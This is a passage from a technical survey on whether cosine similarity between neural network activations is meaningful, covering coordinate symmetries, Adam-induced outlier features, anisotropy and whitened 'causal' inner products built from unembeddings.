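The cosine between two keys is therefore as arbitrary as in the shear example. Many current models use rotary positions, which rotate pairs of coordinates by an angle that depends on the token's place in the text. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) shows that each pair can still be rotated and rescaled separately in the keys without changing the attention scores, as long as the queries are adjusted to compensate. For example, the keys (1, 0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, −1, 0) have a cosine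 of 0. Doubling the first pair in both keys raises the cosine to 0.6, and halving the first pair in every query keeps the scores the same.

This affects KeyDiff, a method that saves memory by discarding stored keys according to their cosine similarity. Yao and colleagues don't dispute that it works, but they point out that two equivalent models could discard different tokens. They propose a distance based on what the keys do:

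$$d(k_1,k_2)^2 = \text{average over queries of } (q\cdot k_1 - q\cdot k_2)^2.$$

This is the mean squared change in the score when one key replaces the other. It is the same in every equivalent model because the scores are the same.

The residual stream allows far fewer changes of coordinates. Before each block reads the stream, most models normalise it, often with RMSNorm, which divides the vector by a multiple of its length. A rotation preserves length, so rotating before or after the division gives the same result. *SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues, 2024) uses this to prove that one can rotate the whole stream without changing the model's output, provided one also adjusts the token vectors, the weights that read from and write to the stream, and the unembeddings. A shear fails because it lengthens (0, 1) but not (1, 0). The normalisation would then divide the two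 by different amounts, and no fixed weights could undo that. The only harmless changes are rotations, reflections and multiplying the entire stream by one constant, none of which affects a cosine.

Ashkboos and colleagues used this freedom to rotate each block's activations onto their directions of greatest variance, then deleted the directions with the least variance. This removed up to 25% of the parameters of Meta's language model Llama 2 70B while keeping 99% of its performance on tasks it had not been further trained on.

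Residual-stream cosines can still be arbitrary for two reasons. First, older models use LayerNorm, which starts by subtracting the average of a vector's coordinates, so that average affects nothing downstream. Adding 2 to every coordinate of (1, −1, 0) and (1, 1, −2) therefore changes no output, but it raises their cosine from 0 to 0.76. Subtracting each vector's average before computing cosines fixes this. Second, normalisation layers usually multiply each coordinate by a learned constant. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the next block's weights can absorb these constants. A cosine computed after this multiplication therefore depends on an arbitrary split between the constants and the weights. Computing it before the multiplication avoids this.

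| Vectors | Changes that preserve every output | Does the cosine survive? |
|---|---|---|
| Between two linear steps | any invertible matrix | no |
| Neurons with GELU or sigmoid | reordering | yes |
| Neurons with ReLU | reordering and positive rescaling | no |
| Queries and keys | any invertible matrix | no |
| Queries and keys with rotary positions | rotating and rescaling each pair of coordinates | no |
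| Residual stream with RMSNorm | rotations, reflections and one overall rescaling | yes |

### Which measures survive

Yao and colleagues sort commonly used measures by the coordinate changes that preserve them. Any invertible change preserves the number of independent directions in a set of activations, the subspace they span, and canonical correlations. Only rotations, reflections and uniform rescaling preserve cosines, angles between subspaces and nearest neighbours. Lengths, distances and the reconstruction error of a sparse autoencoder change even under uniform rescaling.

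Cain recommends canonical correlation and centred kernel alignment (CKA), a popular way to compare two networks, as less dependent on coordinates. The audit supports the recommendation for canonical correlation but puts CKA in the same class as the cosine. Combining measures can also lose a property that one of them has, as in SVCCA, which discards low-variance directions before computing canonical correlations. Which directions have low variance depends on the coordinates.

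A measure that is unaffected by more kinds of changes can detect fewer differences. Yao and colleagues cite a result by Kornblith and colleagues for layers with at least as many neurons as sampled inputs. If the activation vectors are linearly independent, some invertible matrix turns one network's activations exactly into the other's. A measure that ignores all invertible linear changes therefore can't distinguish any two such networks.

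### Probes and steering vectors

A linear probe and a steering vector are both lists of *d* numbers, and researchers often compare them by cosine. A probe *w* reads a feature from an activation by computing *w*·*h*, while a steering vector *v* is something one adds to *h*. When *h* becomes *Dh*, the steering vector has to become *Dv*. The probe has to become *D*⁻ᵀ*w*, because only then does it give the same reading:

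$$(D^{-\top}w)\cdot(Dh) = w\cdot h.$$

Suppose the probe and the steering vector are both (0, 1), so their cosine is 1. After the shear, the probe is still (0, 1), but the steering vector is (1, 1), and the cosine is 0.71. Their dot product, which is how much adding the steering vector raises the probe's reading, is 1 before and after the shear. Yao and colleagues prove that in two or more dimensions, no rule can turn probes into nonzero steering vectors consistently under every invertible change of coordinates, so one first has to choose an inner product.

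Some interventions also need an inner product. To remove a direction from an activation, researchers usually subtract the activation's perpendicular projection onto that direction. Removing (1, 0) from (1, 1) leaves (0, 1), so a neuron with weights (2, 3) receives an input of 3. In the sheared coordinates, the activation is (2, 1) and the direction is still (1, 0), so removing it also leaves (0, 1). But the neuron's weights are now (2, 1), so it receives an input of 1. Such an ablation can therefore give different results in two equivalent networks, while adding a steering vector gives the same result in both if researchers transform the vector along with the activations.

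For a rotation, *D*⁻ᵀ equals *D*, so probes and steering vectors change in the same way, and their cosine in the residual stream is well defined. They can still point in different directions for a statistical reason. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compares the difference between two classes' average activations, Δ*μ*, with the standard linear classifier *w* = *Σ*⁻¹Δ*μ*, where *Σ* describes how activations vary within a class. If the averages differ by (1, 1) but the variance is 1 along the first neuron and 100 along the second, *w* is (1, 0.01). The classifier gives the noisy second neuron very little weight, although the averages differ equally along both neurons. The cosine between *w* and Δ*μ* is 0.71.

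*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) measured such cosines in a language model with 2,304 dimensions. Two directions that each separated real from fake examples almost perfectly had cosines of 0.12 and −0.06 with the direction used for intervention. The paper presents these low cosines as its central result, but they can't by themselves explain why detection succeeds where intervention fails, because the two detection directions also had a cosine of only 0.11 with each other.

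### Does training select the coordinates?

A researcher studying one trained network could reply that its equivalents are irrelevant, since training produced these weights and no others. Yao and colleagues accept that the angles are facts about those weights, but add that drawing a more general conclusion requires showing that the angles recur across training runs.

One reason to expect some recurrence is that most training includes weight decay, a penalty on the sum of the squared weights. Bento and Seabra point out that rotations leave this penalty unchanged but other invertible changes of coordinates generally don't. Weight decay therefore favours some inner products over others, much like the second objective in Steck and colleagues' analysis. The optimiser can even favour individual axes.

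The strongest theoretical result, from Ziyin and Chuang's *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (2025), concerns deep linear networks, which have many layers but no nonlinear functions. Inserting any invertible matrix and its inverse between two layers leaves the loss unchanged, so most of the best solutions have different angles between the hidden vectors for the same inputs. But stochastic gradient descent takes noisy steps, which act approximately like an extra penalty on large gradients. Among networks that compute the same function, this penalty favours particular coordinates. Ziyin and Chuang prove that, at the penalty's minimum, the dot products between hidden vectors are the same up to a constant factor in every layer of every such network, even if the networks differ in depth and width. The cosines are therefore also the same.

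*Parameter Symmetry Potentially Unifies Deep Learning Theory* (2025) found this agreement in two linear networks trained on differently transformed images of handwritten digits, but leaves nonlinear networks for future work. The proof assumes that errors in the training labels don't depend on the input. Weight decay can also interfere, because it balances the sizes of the weights in neighbouring layers, while the noise balances the sizes of their gradients. The cosines may then depend on the training settings.

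For nonlinear networks the evidence is experimental. In *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022) described each of about 20,000 words by its cosines with 300 reference words. They did this for two sets of word vectors, FastText and Word2Vec, which were trained on different data. A word's two original vectors had an average cosine of 0.01, but its two lists of cosines had an average cosine of 0.86. The closest match to a word's list in the other set was usually the same word. The two sets shared a little over half of each word's neighbours on average (a Jaccard overlap of 0.34 to 0.39).

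Theus and colleagues aligned separately trained GPT-2 models by rotating the residual stream and reordering neurons and attention heads. Moving in a straight line between the aligned models' weights then raised the loss little or not at all. Since rotations preserve cosines, this suggests that residual-stream cosines were similar in the two models. Godfrey and colleagues joined the early layers of one ReLU image classifier to the later layers of another. Reordering and rescaling the neurons kept the drop in accuracy below about 10% at most of the layers, but an unrestricted linear map did better, so one network's neurons were not just reordered and rescaled copies of the other's.

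In *From Bricks to Bridges*, Cannistraci, Moschella and colleagues (2023) trained image autoencoders, networks that compress and rebuild images, five times each from different random starting weights. They compared the runs using cosines and three kinds of distance. Which measure agreed best across runs depended on the architecture and the dataset, and the cosine was not consistently the best. This result challenges the idea that angles are what training runs have in common.

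The stability of cosines across models can even differ between two sets of vectors in the same model. Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, computed the cosines between the vectors of 20,000 tokens in models of different sizes from the same family. The cosines correlated strongly across most GPT-2 and Llama 3 models but weakly across Gemma 2 models. The larger Llama 3 models have separate vectors for representing a token as input (embeddings) and for predicting it (unembeddings). Across these models, the cosines between unembeddings correlated strongly, but those between embeddings did not.

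## Transformer coordinates that dominate the comparison

Rotating the residual stream of a model with RMSNorm changes neither the model's outputs nor the cosine between any two activation vectors, so that cosine is well defined. It can still be almost useless, because in many trained models a few coordinates are so large that they determine the cosine almost entirely. Since the stream has no special axes in theory, one would expect a large feature to be spread over all the coordinates instead.

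### Unusually large values along particular axes

Tim Dettmers found coordinates in large transformers with values up to 20 times larger than any other. Elhage and colleagues looked for the same effect in a model with 200 million parameters and a residual stream of 1,280 coordinates. They ran the model on 128 sequences of 1,024 tokens and called a value an outlier if its magnitude exceeded 6. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 coordinates produced at least one outlier.

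The threshold of 6 is arbitrary, so they also measured the kurtosis of each activation vector, which shows how heavy the tails of its *d* values are:

$$\text{kurtosis}(x) = \frac{\frac{1}{d}\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^4}{\left(\frac{1}{d}\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2\right)^2}.$$

Values drawn from a bell curve have a kurtosis of 3. A vector with a single nonzero coordinate out of 1,280 has a kurtosis of about 1,280. If the axes had no special role, each feature would point in a random direction, and the coordinates of a random direction in a large space look like draws from a bell curve. Sums of such draws do too, so the activation vector should have a kurtosis of 3. A higher value therefore indicates a privileged basis, but a value of 3 doesn't rule one out.

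The kurtosis of the model's activations was far above 3. It fell to almost exactly 3 when Elhage and colleagues applied a random rotation to the same activations, so the large values had been aligned with the coordinate axes.

LayerNorm was one possible cause of the heavy tails, because the mean it subtracts and its learned scales depend on the axes. But when Elhage and colleagues replaced it with a version that has a single scale and subtracts nothing, the tails became, if anything, heavier.

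Another possible explanation was rounding. Computers lose precision when they add numbers of very different sizes, so a network might benefit from keeping large and small features in separate coordinates. But rotating the finished model, including its weights, raised its loss by much less than the difference in loss between models trained from two random starting points. Rounding could still matter during training, so the researchers also trained models with fixed random rotations between the stream and the layers. These models learned as well as the ordinary one, and the kurtosis of their streams was almost exactly 3.

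In one of these models, every layer used the same rotation, and the vectors had heavy tails again once rotated into the layers' own axes. In the other, each layer used a different rotation, and only slight tails appeared. The outliers therefore seem to come from the axes in which the layers store their weights, and to appear only when many layers share those axes.

### Adam's scaling of each coordinate

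The remaining possible cause was the optimiser, Adam. Adam rescales each coordinate separately, so its steps depend on the choice of axes, unlike those of stochastic gradient descent (SGD). If the first gradient is (1, 10), Adam's first step has equal size along both axes. If we rotate the axes so that one lies along the gradient, the step is parallel to the gradient instead. Elhage and colleagues blamed Adam only tentatively, because they had reached this explanation by elimination and had not trained a model without Adam.

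A later experiment trained the same 12-million-parameter language model on short children's stories twice, once with Adam and once with SGD with momentum, which averages recent gradients. SGD needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. Excess kurtosis, which is kurtosis minus 3, rose above 100 with Adam and stayed near 0 with SGD. *S2D* (2026) treats comparisons like this as evidence that the extreme size of the outliers is mostly a by-product of the optimiser.

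In *From Attention to Activation*, Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) ran a similar comparison on a GPT-2 model with 130 million parameters. They also built OrthoAdam, which rotates each gradient into random axes, applies Adam's rule there and rotates the resulting step back to the original axes.

| Optimiser | Kurtosis | Perplexity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 140 | 26.6 |
| RMSProp (rescales each coordinate, no momentum) | 70.5 | 27.4 |
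| SGD with momentum, 8 times longer training | 5.0 | 25.3 |
| SGD, 8 times longer training | 3.2 | 33.4 |
| OrthoAdam | 3.0 | 26.8 |

The OrthoAdam row is the most useful because that model trained for as long as the Adam model and predicted text about equally well, so its low kurtosis can't be a side effect of slow or poor training.

Normalisation and softmax also contribute to the outliers. All the models in the table had a single-scale normalisation and a modified softmax in their attention layers. With OrthoAdam, kurtosis was 323 when the softmax was the ordinary one and 381 when each coordinate had its own normalisation scale. The ordinary softmax matters because each attention head's weights must sum to 1 even when no token is relevant, and the surplus tends to go to the first token. In a separate set of longer runs, OrthoAdam alone lowered the average kurtosis from 142 to 20 on later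 tokens but only from 515 to 446 on the first. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024) likewise attributes outliers to an interaction between architecture and optimiser, and reduced them by removing the standard normalisation layers.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists GLM-5, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V4 among the recent models pretrained with Muon, which replaces Adam for most of their weights. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) explains that Muon rescales whole directions of a weight matrix's gradient instead of individual entries, so rotating the axes rotates its step as well. A 1.4-billion-parameter model trained with Muon on a trillion tokens, with changes to its normalisation and embeddings, had an excess kurtosis of 0.04. But Adam is usually still used for the embeddings, so a large model trained with Muon may still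 have outliers in its residual stream.

### One shared coordinate of size 10

Take the vectors *a* = (10, 1, 0) and *b* = (10, 0, 1). Apart from the first coordinate they have nothing in common, and without it their cosine is 0. With it,

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{10 \cdot 10 + 1 \cdot 0 + 0 \cdot 1}{\sqrt{101}\,\sqrt{101}} = \frac{100}{101} \approx 0.99.$$

Suppose *a* = (10, 1, 0) and *b* = (10, 0, 1) belong to a set of four vectors that also contains (10, −1, 0) and (10, 0, −1). The mean of the set is (10, 0, 0). Subtracting it turns *a* and *b* into (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), whose cosine is 0. The mean has to come from a larger set than *a* and *b* alone, because centring two different vectors on their own mean always makes them point in opposite directions.

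Now suppose there are four more vectors, identical to the first four except that their first coordinate is −10 instead of 10. The mean of all eight is zero, so centring changes nothing and the cosine of *a* and *b* is still 0.99. The vectors *a* and (−10, 1, 0) differ only in the first coordinate, but their cosine is −0.98.

Standardising also divides each centred coordinate by its standard deviation, so the first coordinate still contributes to the cosine, but no more than any other. The standard deviations are 10, 0.71 and 0.71, so *a* becomes (1, 1.41, 0), *b* becomes (1, 0, 1.41), and their cosine is 1/3. The cosine between *a* and (−10, 1, 0) is now also 1/3.

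| Treatment | First coordinate always 10 | First coordinate 10 or −10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Subtract the mean | 0 | 0.99 |
| Standardise (dropping a constant coordinate) | 0 | 0.33 |

Unlike centring, standardising gives results that depend on the basis. If we rotate the vectors, the mean rotates with them, so cosines after centring stay the same. But if a rotation spreads the varying first coordinate evenly over hundreds of others, all the coordinates have about the same standard deviation, and dividing by it changes the cosines almost not at all. *QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024) applies rotations of this kind to trained language models so that they can store activations in 4 bits. The rotations themselves don't change the models' output. Two equivalent models can therefore have the same raw cosines and very different standardised ones. Standardising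 works on ordinary models because training happened to align the outliers with the axes.

### The narrow cone

Researchers noticed the large coordinates' effect on cosines before anyone traced those coordinates to the optimiser. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, measured the average cosine between the vectors of randomly chosen words in different sentences. This average would be 0 if the vectors pointed evenly in all directions. In GPT-2 it was roughly 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and almost 1 in the last layer. Ethayarajh interpreted this as vectors crowding into a narrow cone, and corrected for it by subtracting the average cosine of random pairs from every measurement.

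In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) found that the cone came from a few coordinates. They averaged each coordinate's term in the cosine over 500,000 random pairs of tokens. In GPT-2's last layer, three of the 768 coordinates supplied 97% of the average cosine. In two layers of XLNet, another early language model, one coordinate supplied over 99%. The leading coordinate in XLNet's last layer had a mean of 180, while the others averaged −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.77.

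A large constant coordinate would raise every cosine without changing which pairs are most similar. To find out whether the outliers also changed the ranking, Timkey and van Schijndel removed the leading coordinates and correlated the new cosines with the old ones. In XLNet's last layer, the new cosines explained only 3% of the variance in the originals after a single coordinate was removed. In GPT-2's last layer, they explained 82% after one coordinate was removed and 23% after three. Subtracting Ethayarajh's baseline can't correct the ranking, because it lowers every cosine by the same amount.

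They then set individual coordinates to zero and measured how much the predicted probabilities changed. In the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, zeroing the coordinates that dominated the cosine had almost no effect. The mismatch was milder in BERT, and *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) cites earlier work in which removing BERT's outlier coordinates harmed the model. So it would be wrong to dismiss these coordinates as noise. They often respond to full stops or to the first position in the text, information that a network may well need but that has little to do with whether two words mean the same thing.

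Standardising made cosines agree better with human ratings of word similarity in nearly every layer of all four models tested. Subtracting the mean alone helped in most models, but not in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the large coordinates also varied a lot, as in the example with 10 and −10. After standardising, the last layers matched human ratings about as well as the middle ones, so late layers had appeared to lose word meaning only because the cosines were computed on unstandardised coordinates.

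Word frequency distorts cosines in a different way, by making them too low for frequent words. Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022), in *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*, tested BERT on pairs of sentences that share a word, using expert labels for whether the word has the same meaning in both. They classified the meanings as the same when the cosine between the word's two embeddings was above 0.8, the cutoff that worked best on the training pairs. Among the tenth of examples with the most frequent words, experts labelled 54% as having the same meaning, but only 25% had cosines above the cutoff. The effect persisted after they controlled for how many senses a word has.

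Frequent words have more scattered vectors. For each of about 39,600 words, Zhou and colleagues found the smallest ball containing ten of its vectors, and the radius correlated at 0.62 with the logarithm of the word's frequency. Adding frequency to a linear prediction of human ratings raised the share of variance explained only from 44.3% to 44.6%, so there is no simple correction. They leave open whether treatments such as standardising would reduce the distortion.

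### Newer models and other measures

GPT-2 is an extreme case. Parupudi compared 19 similarity measures on 19 text encoders, including Qwen2.5 and Mistral models with 7 billion parameters. In nine of the encoders, a single coordinate accounted for more than 1% of the total variance. In GPT-2 it accounted for 41%, and the average cosine similarity between random pairs of sentences was 0.996.

On those nine encoders, the best alternative to cosine improved the rank correlation with human labels by 0.055 on average. Comparing the order of the coordinates instead of their values gave nearly all of that gain, because a giant coordinate then counts only as the highest rank. On the other ten encoders, the best alternative gained 0.001. Most of these ten had been trained to make cosine match meaning, but the presence of a dominant coordinate predicted the gain better than this training did. E5-Mistral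 had the training but still had a dominant coordinate, and the alternatives improved its correlation with human labels.

Parupudi also removed the ten directions of greatest variance from each encoder. On the nine affected encoders, the correlation between cosine and human labels rose from 0.324 to 0.417, and the other measures' advantage over cosine fell by 87%. Removing ten random directions reduced that advantage by only 10%. On the other encoders, removing the top directions made cosine slightly worse, so those directions held useful information. These results concern the first reading of a cosine, as similarity of meaning, and don't test whether the improved similarities better predict a network's behaviour.

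The crowding also appears outside text and in more recent models. *Assessing the Impact of Anisotropy in Neural Representations of Speech* (2025) found coordinates with disproportionately large means in the speech model wav2vec2. Neutral sentences had almost parallel activation vectors in Gemma-3, a model from 2025. *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (2024) argues that self-attention itself produces the crowding, and reports average cosines in several kinds of transformer that would be very unlikely if the vectors were evenly spread.

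This is compatible with the evidence against Adam, because the two explanations address different facts. A rotation can reduce kurtosis from hundreds to 3 without changing any cosines, so Adam can explain why the large values lie along the axes while something else explains why the vectors share a direction. Kaul and colleagues' results don't settle why the vectors share a direction. In their 130-million-parameter model, OrthoAdam reduced the largest activation from 432 to 43.5. But a rotation that spread a value of 432 evenly over 768 coordinates would leave about 16 in each, so the vectors could still have a large component in common. Finding out whether cosines are informative in a model without outlier coordinates would require a separate measurement.

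### Directions privileged by content

In August 2026, Nelson Guda proposed a different meaning of "privileged" in two posts and a preprint. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (Guda, 2026) defines the prediction direction as the direction of the unembedding of the token that a model is about to predict. This is a single direction that changes with the prediction, so it is not a basis. It also does not depend on the axes, because rotating the model would rotate it too.

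For each prompt, Guda removes the part of the activation vector along this direction. He calls the directions in which the remainders vary most across prompts D, the next group S, and the rest F. All three groups are exactly orthogonal to the prediction direction by construction, so when he describes D as close to the prediction, he means only that its variance is high, as he acknowledges in one of the posts.

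Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions are usually about 89 to 91 degrees apart. The prediction direction was 84 to 87 degrees from the main axes of variance, so it is, if anything, closer to them than a random direction would be, although Guda finds these angles striking.

In an experiment on ten instruction-tuned models, Guda scrambled one group of directions at every step while a model continued a story. Scrambling D changed the first token in 64% of cases and often changed the kind of response, for example from a story to a question about the story. When S was scrambled, the text usually began as before and diverged after about five or six tokens. With 12 random directions scrambled instead, it diverged after about 23 tokens.

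These results show that directions of high variance matter, which is a weaker claim than Guda makes. Twelve random directions out of thousands account for little of the variance, so scrambling them moves the activation much less than scrambling D does. Because the prediction direction is nearly orthogonal to the main axes of variance, removing it first should hardly change D. The same experiment on ordinary principal components, the directions of greatest variance found without removing anything, might well give the same result.

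Guda also reports that in F, prompts from the same group were less similar than prompts from different groups in 27 of 30 combinations of model and prompt set. Simple arithmetic could produce this result, which Guda considers a surprising property of the models. If D and S contain all the differences between the groups' averages, every group has the same average in F, and the deviations of its prompts from that average sum to zero. In a group of two, the deviations would be opposite. In a group of 16 with equally long deviations, their average cosine would be −1/15, compared with 0 between groups. Guda leaves the overall mean in F, which raises both numbers but doesn't change their order. D and S could have contained all the differences between averages in at least one prompt set. It had 14 groups of 16, whose averages can differ along at most 13 directions, and D and S together had about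 14.

How tightly the prompts cluster locally is better evidence for the prediction direction. Clustering was stronger in D than in F, and ordinary principal components reproduced 80% of this difference on the simplest prompts but only 46% on the most varied. Something about removing the prediction direction therefore matters on the most varied prompts. Showing that it is the prediction would require repeating the analysis with the unembeddings of other tokens, a control that Guda lists as missing.

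Guda's posts also discuss a study from Anthropic, which he calls concurrent and does not build on. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, look for the concepts that a model is ready to put into words. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the study, appeared on 6 July. Whereas Guda uses the same unembedding in every layer, they correct for what the later layers do to a vector. They compute

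$$J_\ell = \text{average of } \frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}},$$

which describes how a small change to the stream in layer *ℓ* at token *t* affects the final activation at that token or a later one, *t*′. The average covers a thousand prompts. Token *i* then has the direction *J*ₗᵀ*u*ᵢ in that layer, where *u*ᵢ is its unembedding. Moving an activation along this direction makes the model more likely, on average, to produce the token now or later.

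The method selects directions by their effect on the output, so they are expected to affect what the model writes. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed these representations, the model still wrote fluently but struggled with complex reasoning. This is stronger evidence that the representations matter, because the method did not select for reasoning. Gurnee and colleagues call them privileged because of their role in reasoning. The intervention supports this claim directly, whereas Guda's case rests largely on variance.

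The boundary of the privileged set is less certain. There are more tokens than dimensions, so the token directions may span the entire stream. Gurnee and colleagues therefore include an activation only if it is a sum of a few token directions with no negative weights, and they admit that the limit on the number of directions is somewhat arbitrary. Without an extension, the method also misses concepts that take more than one token to express.

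## An inner product built from a model's vocabulary

Standardising gives every coordinate the same variance, so its result depends on the choice of axes. Whitening removes this dependence by equalising the variance in all directions. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) proposes whitening with a model's unembeddings. The resulting causal inner product is meant to make two concepts orthogonal whenever they can vary independently.

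### Concepts that can vary independently

Park, Choe and Veitch define a concept as something one can change about the output while leaving the rest as it is. Two concepts are causally separable if every combination of them makes sense. Changing English to French and changing male to female are separable, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. Changing English to French and changing English to Russian are not, because a word can't become French and Russian at once.

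If a concept such as gender has a direction, the difference between the unembeddings of "queen" and "king" should be parallel to the difference between those of "woman" and "man". The dot product of the first difference with the final activation gives the log-odds of "queen" over "king", so the difference works as a probe. Steering requires a different vector, one that raises "queen" relative to "king" when added to the activation but doesn't raise "roi" (French for "king") relative to "king".

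A toy vocabulary in two dimensions shows why the two vectors can differ:

$$\text{king} = (0,0), \quad \text{queen} = (1,0), \quad \text{roi} = (1,1), \quad \text{reine} = (2,1).$$

The male-to-female direction is (1, 0) and the English-to-French direction is (1, 1), so their ordinary cosine is 0.71. Adding (1, 0) to the activation raises both "queen" and "roi" by 1 relative to "king". Adding (1, −1) also raises "queen" by 1 relative to "king", but doesn't change "roi" relative to "king".

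### The formula and its assumptions

Let *Σ* be the covariance matrix of the unembeddings, with every token in the vocabulary counted equally:

$$\Sigma = \text{average over tokens of } (u_i - \bar u)(u_i - \bar u)^\top,$$

where *ū* is the mean unembedding. The causal inner product of two concept directions *u* and *v* is *u*ᵀ*Σ*⁻¹*v*, and the corresponding cosine is

$$\cos_\Sigma(u,v) = \frac{u^\top \Sigma^{-1} v}{\sqrt{u^\top \Sigma^{-1} u}\,\sqrt{v^\top \Sigma^{-1} v}}.$$

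This equals the ordinary cosine after whitening, which multiplies each direction by *Σ*^(−1/2), because

$$(\Sigma^{-1/2}u)\cdot(\Sigma^{-1/2}v) = u^\top \Sigma^{-1} v.$$

For the toy vocabulary,

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.25 \\ 0.25 & 0.25 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & -4 \\ -4 & 8 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The two concept directions now have an inner product of 0. Multiplying the male-to-female direction by *Σ*⁻¹ gives (4, −4), which is parallel to the steering vector (1, −1). Park, Choe and Veitch prove that a causal inner product converts a concept's probe into its steering vector in this way if there are enough separable concepts.

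The whitened cosine is also the same in every equivalent output layer. Suppose we replace each unembedding *u*ᵢ by *Au*ᵢ + *β*, where *A* is invertible, and adjust the activations to compensate. The shift *β* drops out of all differences, and *Σ* becomes *AΣA*ᵀ, so

$$(Au)^\top (A\Sigma A^\top)^{-1}(Av) = u^\top \Sigma^{-1} v.$$

Yao and colleagues describe the linear representation hypothesis as a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations count as the same. The whitened cosine has the same value for all of these output layers, so its value is definite. Any other covariance matrix that transforms in the same way would also give a definite value, so the choice of *Σ* needs another argument.

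The argument is about randomly chosen words. Learning that a random entry in the vocabulary is French tells us little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. Park, Choe and Veitch therefore assume that the steering vectors of two separable concepts give uncorrelated dot products with a random unembedding. If *M* is the matrix of the inner product, the steering vectors are *Mu* and *Mv*, and the assumption requires

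$$u^\top M \Sigma M v = 0,$$

while orthogonality requires *u*ᵀ*Mv* = 0. With *M* = *Σ*⁻¹ the two conditions become identical.

The proof also needs as many mutually separable concepts as there are dimensions, which is 4,096 for the model they tested. It still leaves one free number per concept. They set all these numbers to 1 and say they have no principled reason for that choice. Under the assumptions, *Σ*⁻¹ makes the basic concepts orthogonal whatever the numbers are, but the numbers affect the angles between mixtures of concepts.

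Some of the assumptions are hard to satisfy with real words. Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues, in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, point out that "king" and "queen" differ in sex but also name different playing cards, so the pair doesn't isolate one concept. The definition also relies on pairs of single tokens, and it's unclear which pairs would express sycophancy or truthfulness.

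### The test on LLaMA-2

Park, Choe and Veitch tested 27 concepts in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2. Most were grammatical or semantic contrasts from a standard analogy test, such as "accept" and "accepted" or "Austria" and "Vienna", and four were pairs of languages. Each concept had between 4 and 63 word pairs, and its direction was the average difference between the paired words' vectors. To check that the direction was real, they left out one pair at a time and projected its difference onto the average of the others. The held-out differences aligned with the concept's direction much better than differences between random words, except for the concept linking a thing to one of its parts ("bus" and "seats").

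Most pairs of concepts were nearly orthogonal after whitening, and the exceptions mostly made sense. The ten verb concepts overlapped with one another, as did the language pairs. Capitalisation overlapped with every language pair except the French and Spanish one, whose languages have similar capitalisation rules.

They then steered the model on 15 prompts that it would normally complete with "king". Adding the male-to-female steering vector raised "queen", but not "King", relative to "king". After "Long live the", "queen" became the most likely word at a strength of 0.2, and "king" had left the top five by 0.4. This is weaker evidence than it may seem. The steering vector changes the log-odds of "queen" over "king" by the same dot product for every prompt, so the 15 prompts repeat one measurement that depends only on the unembeddings.

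The ordinary cosine did surprisingly well on the same model. Most separable concepts were close to orthogonal, but the contrast between common and rare words overlapped with many others, and whitening reduced that overlap. Whitening also revealed an overlap between English–French and the other pairs involving French, which the ordinary cosine didn't show. In Gemma-2B, the whitened cosine reflected the concepts' meanings and the ordinary one didn't. Park, Choe and Veitch suggest that this is because Gemma uses the same vectors for input and output, which would make the origin meaningful.

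### Categories and hierarchies

Many concepts, such as "animal", have no natural opposite in the way that "king" has "queen". *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) extended the theory to such concepts by giving each category a vector with a length as well as a direction.

Suppose one adds the animal vector to the final activation. This should make animal words more likely without favouring mammals over birds, so every animal word has to have the same dot product with the vector. All other words have to share a second value, which a suitable choice of origin sets to 0. If ℓ is the vector and *g*ᵢ the whitened unembedding of word *i*, then

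$$\ell \cdot g_i = \begin{cases} \lVert \ell \rVert^2 & \text{if word } i \text{ is an animal,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where the first value fixes the length of ℓ. From this they derive that a parent category is orthogonal to the difference between its child and itself:

$$\ell_{\text{animal}} \cdot (\ell_{\text{mammal}} - \ell_{\text{animal}}) = 0.$$

The mammal vector is then the animal vector plus a part orthogonal to it. The animal vector is also orthogonal to the difference between the bird and mammal vectors. The vectors for a set of mutually exclusive categories form the vertices of a simplex, which is a triangle for three categories and a tetrahedron for four.

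They tested this on 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy. Each category had at least 50 words in Gemma-2B's vocabulary. They repeated the noun tests on LLaMA-3-8B with largely similar results. To compute each category's vector, they used a variant of linear discriminant analysis, a method for finding a direction along which the category's words have similar values and differ from other words.

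In Gemma-2B, adding the plant-to-animal direction raised the log-odds of animal words relative to plant words by 5.13. It changed the log-odds of reptile words relative to mammal words by only −0.06 on average, but the standard deviation across word pairs was 1.22, so the odds for a typical pair rose or fell by a factor of about three. The theory's predictions therefore hold for the category averages but only roughly for individual words.

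### Opposites, nonsense and untrained weights

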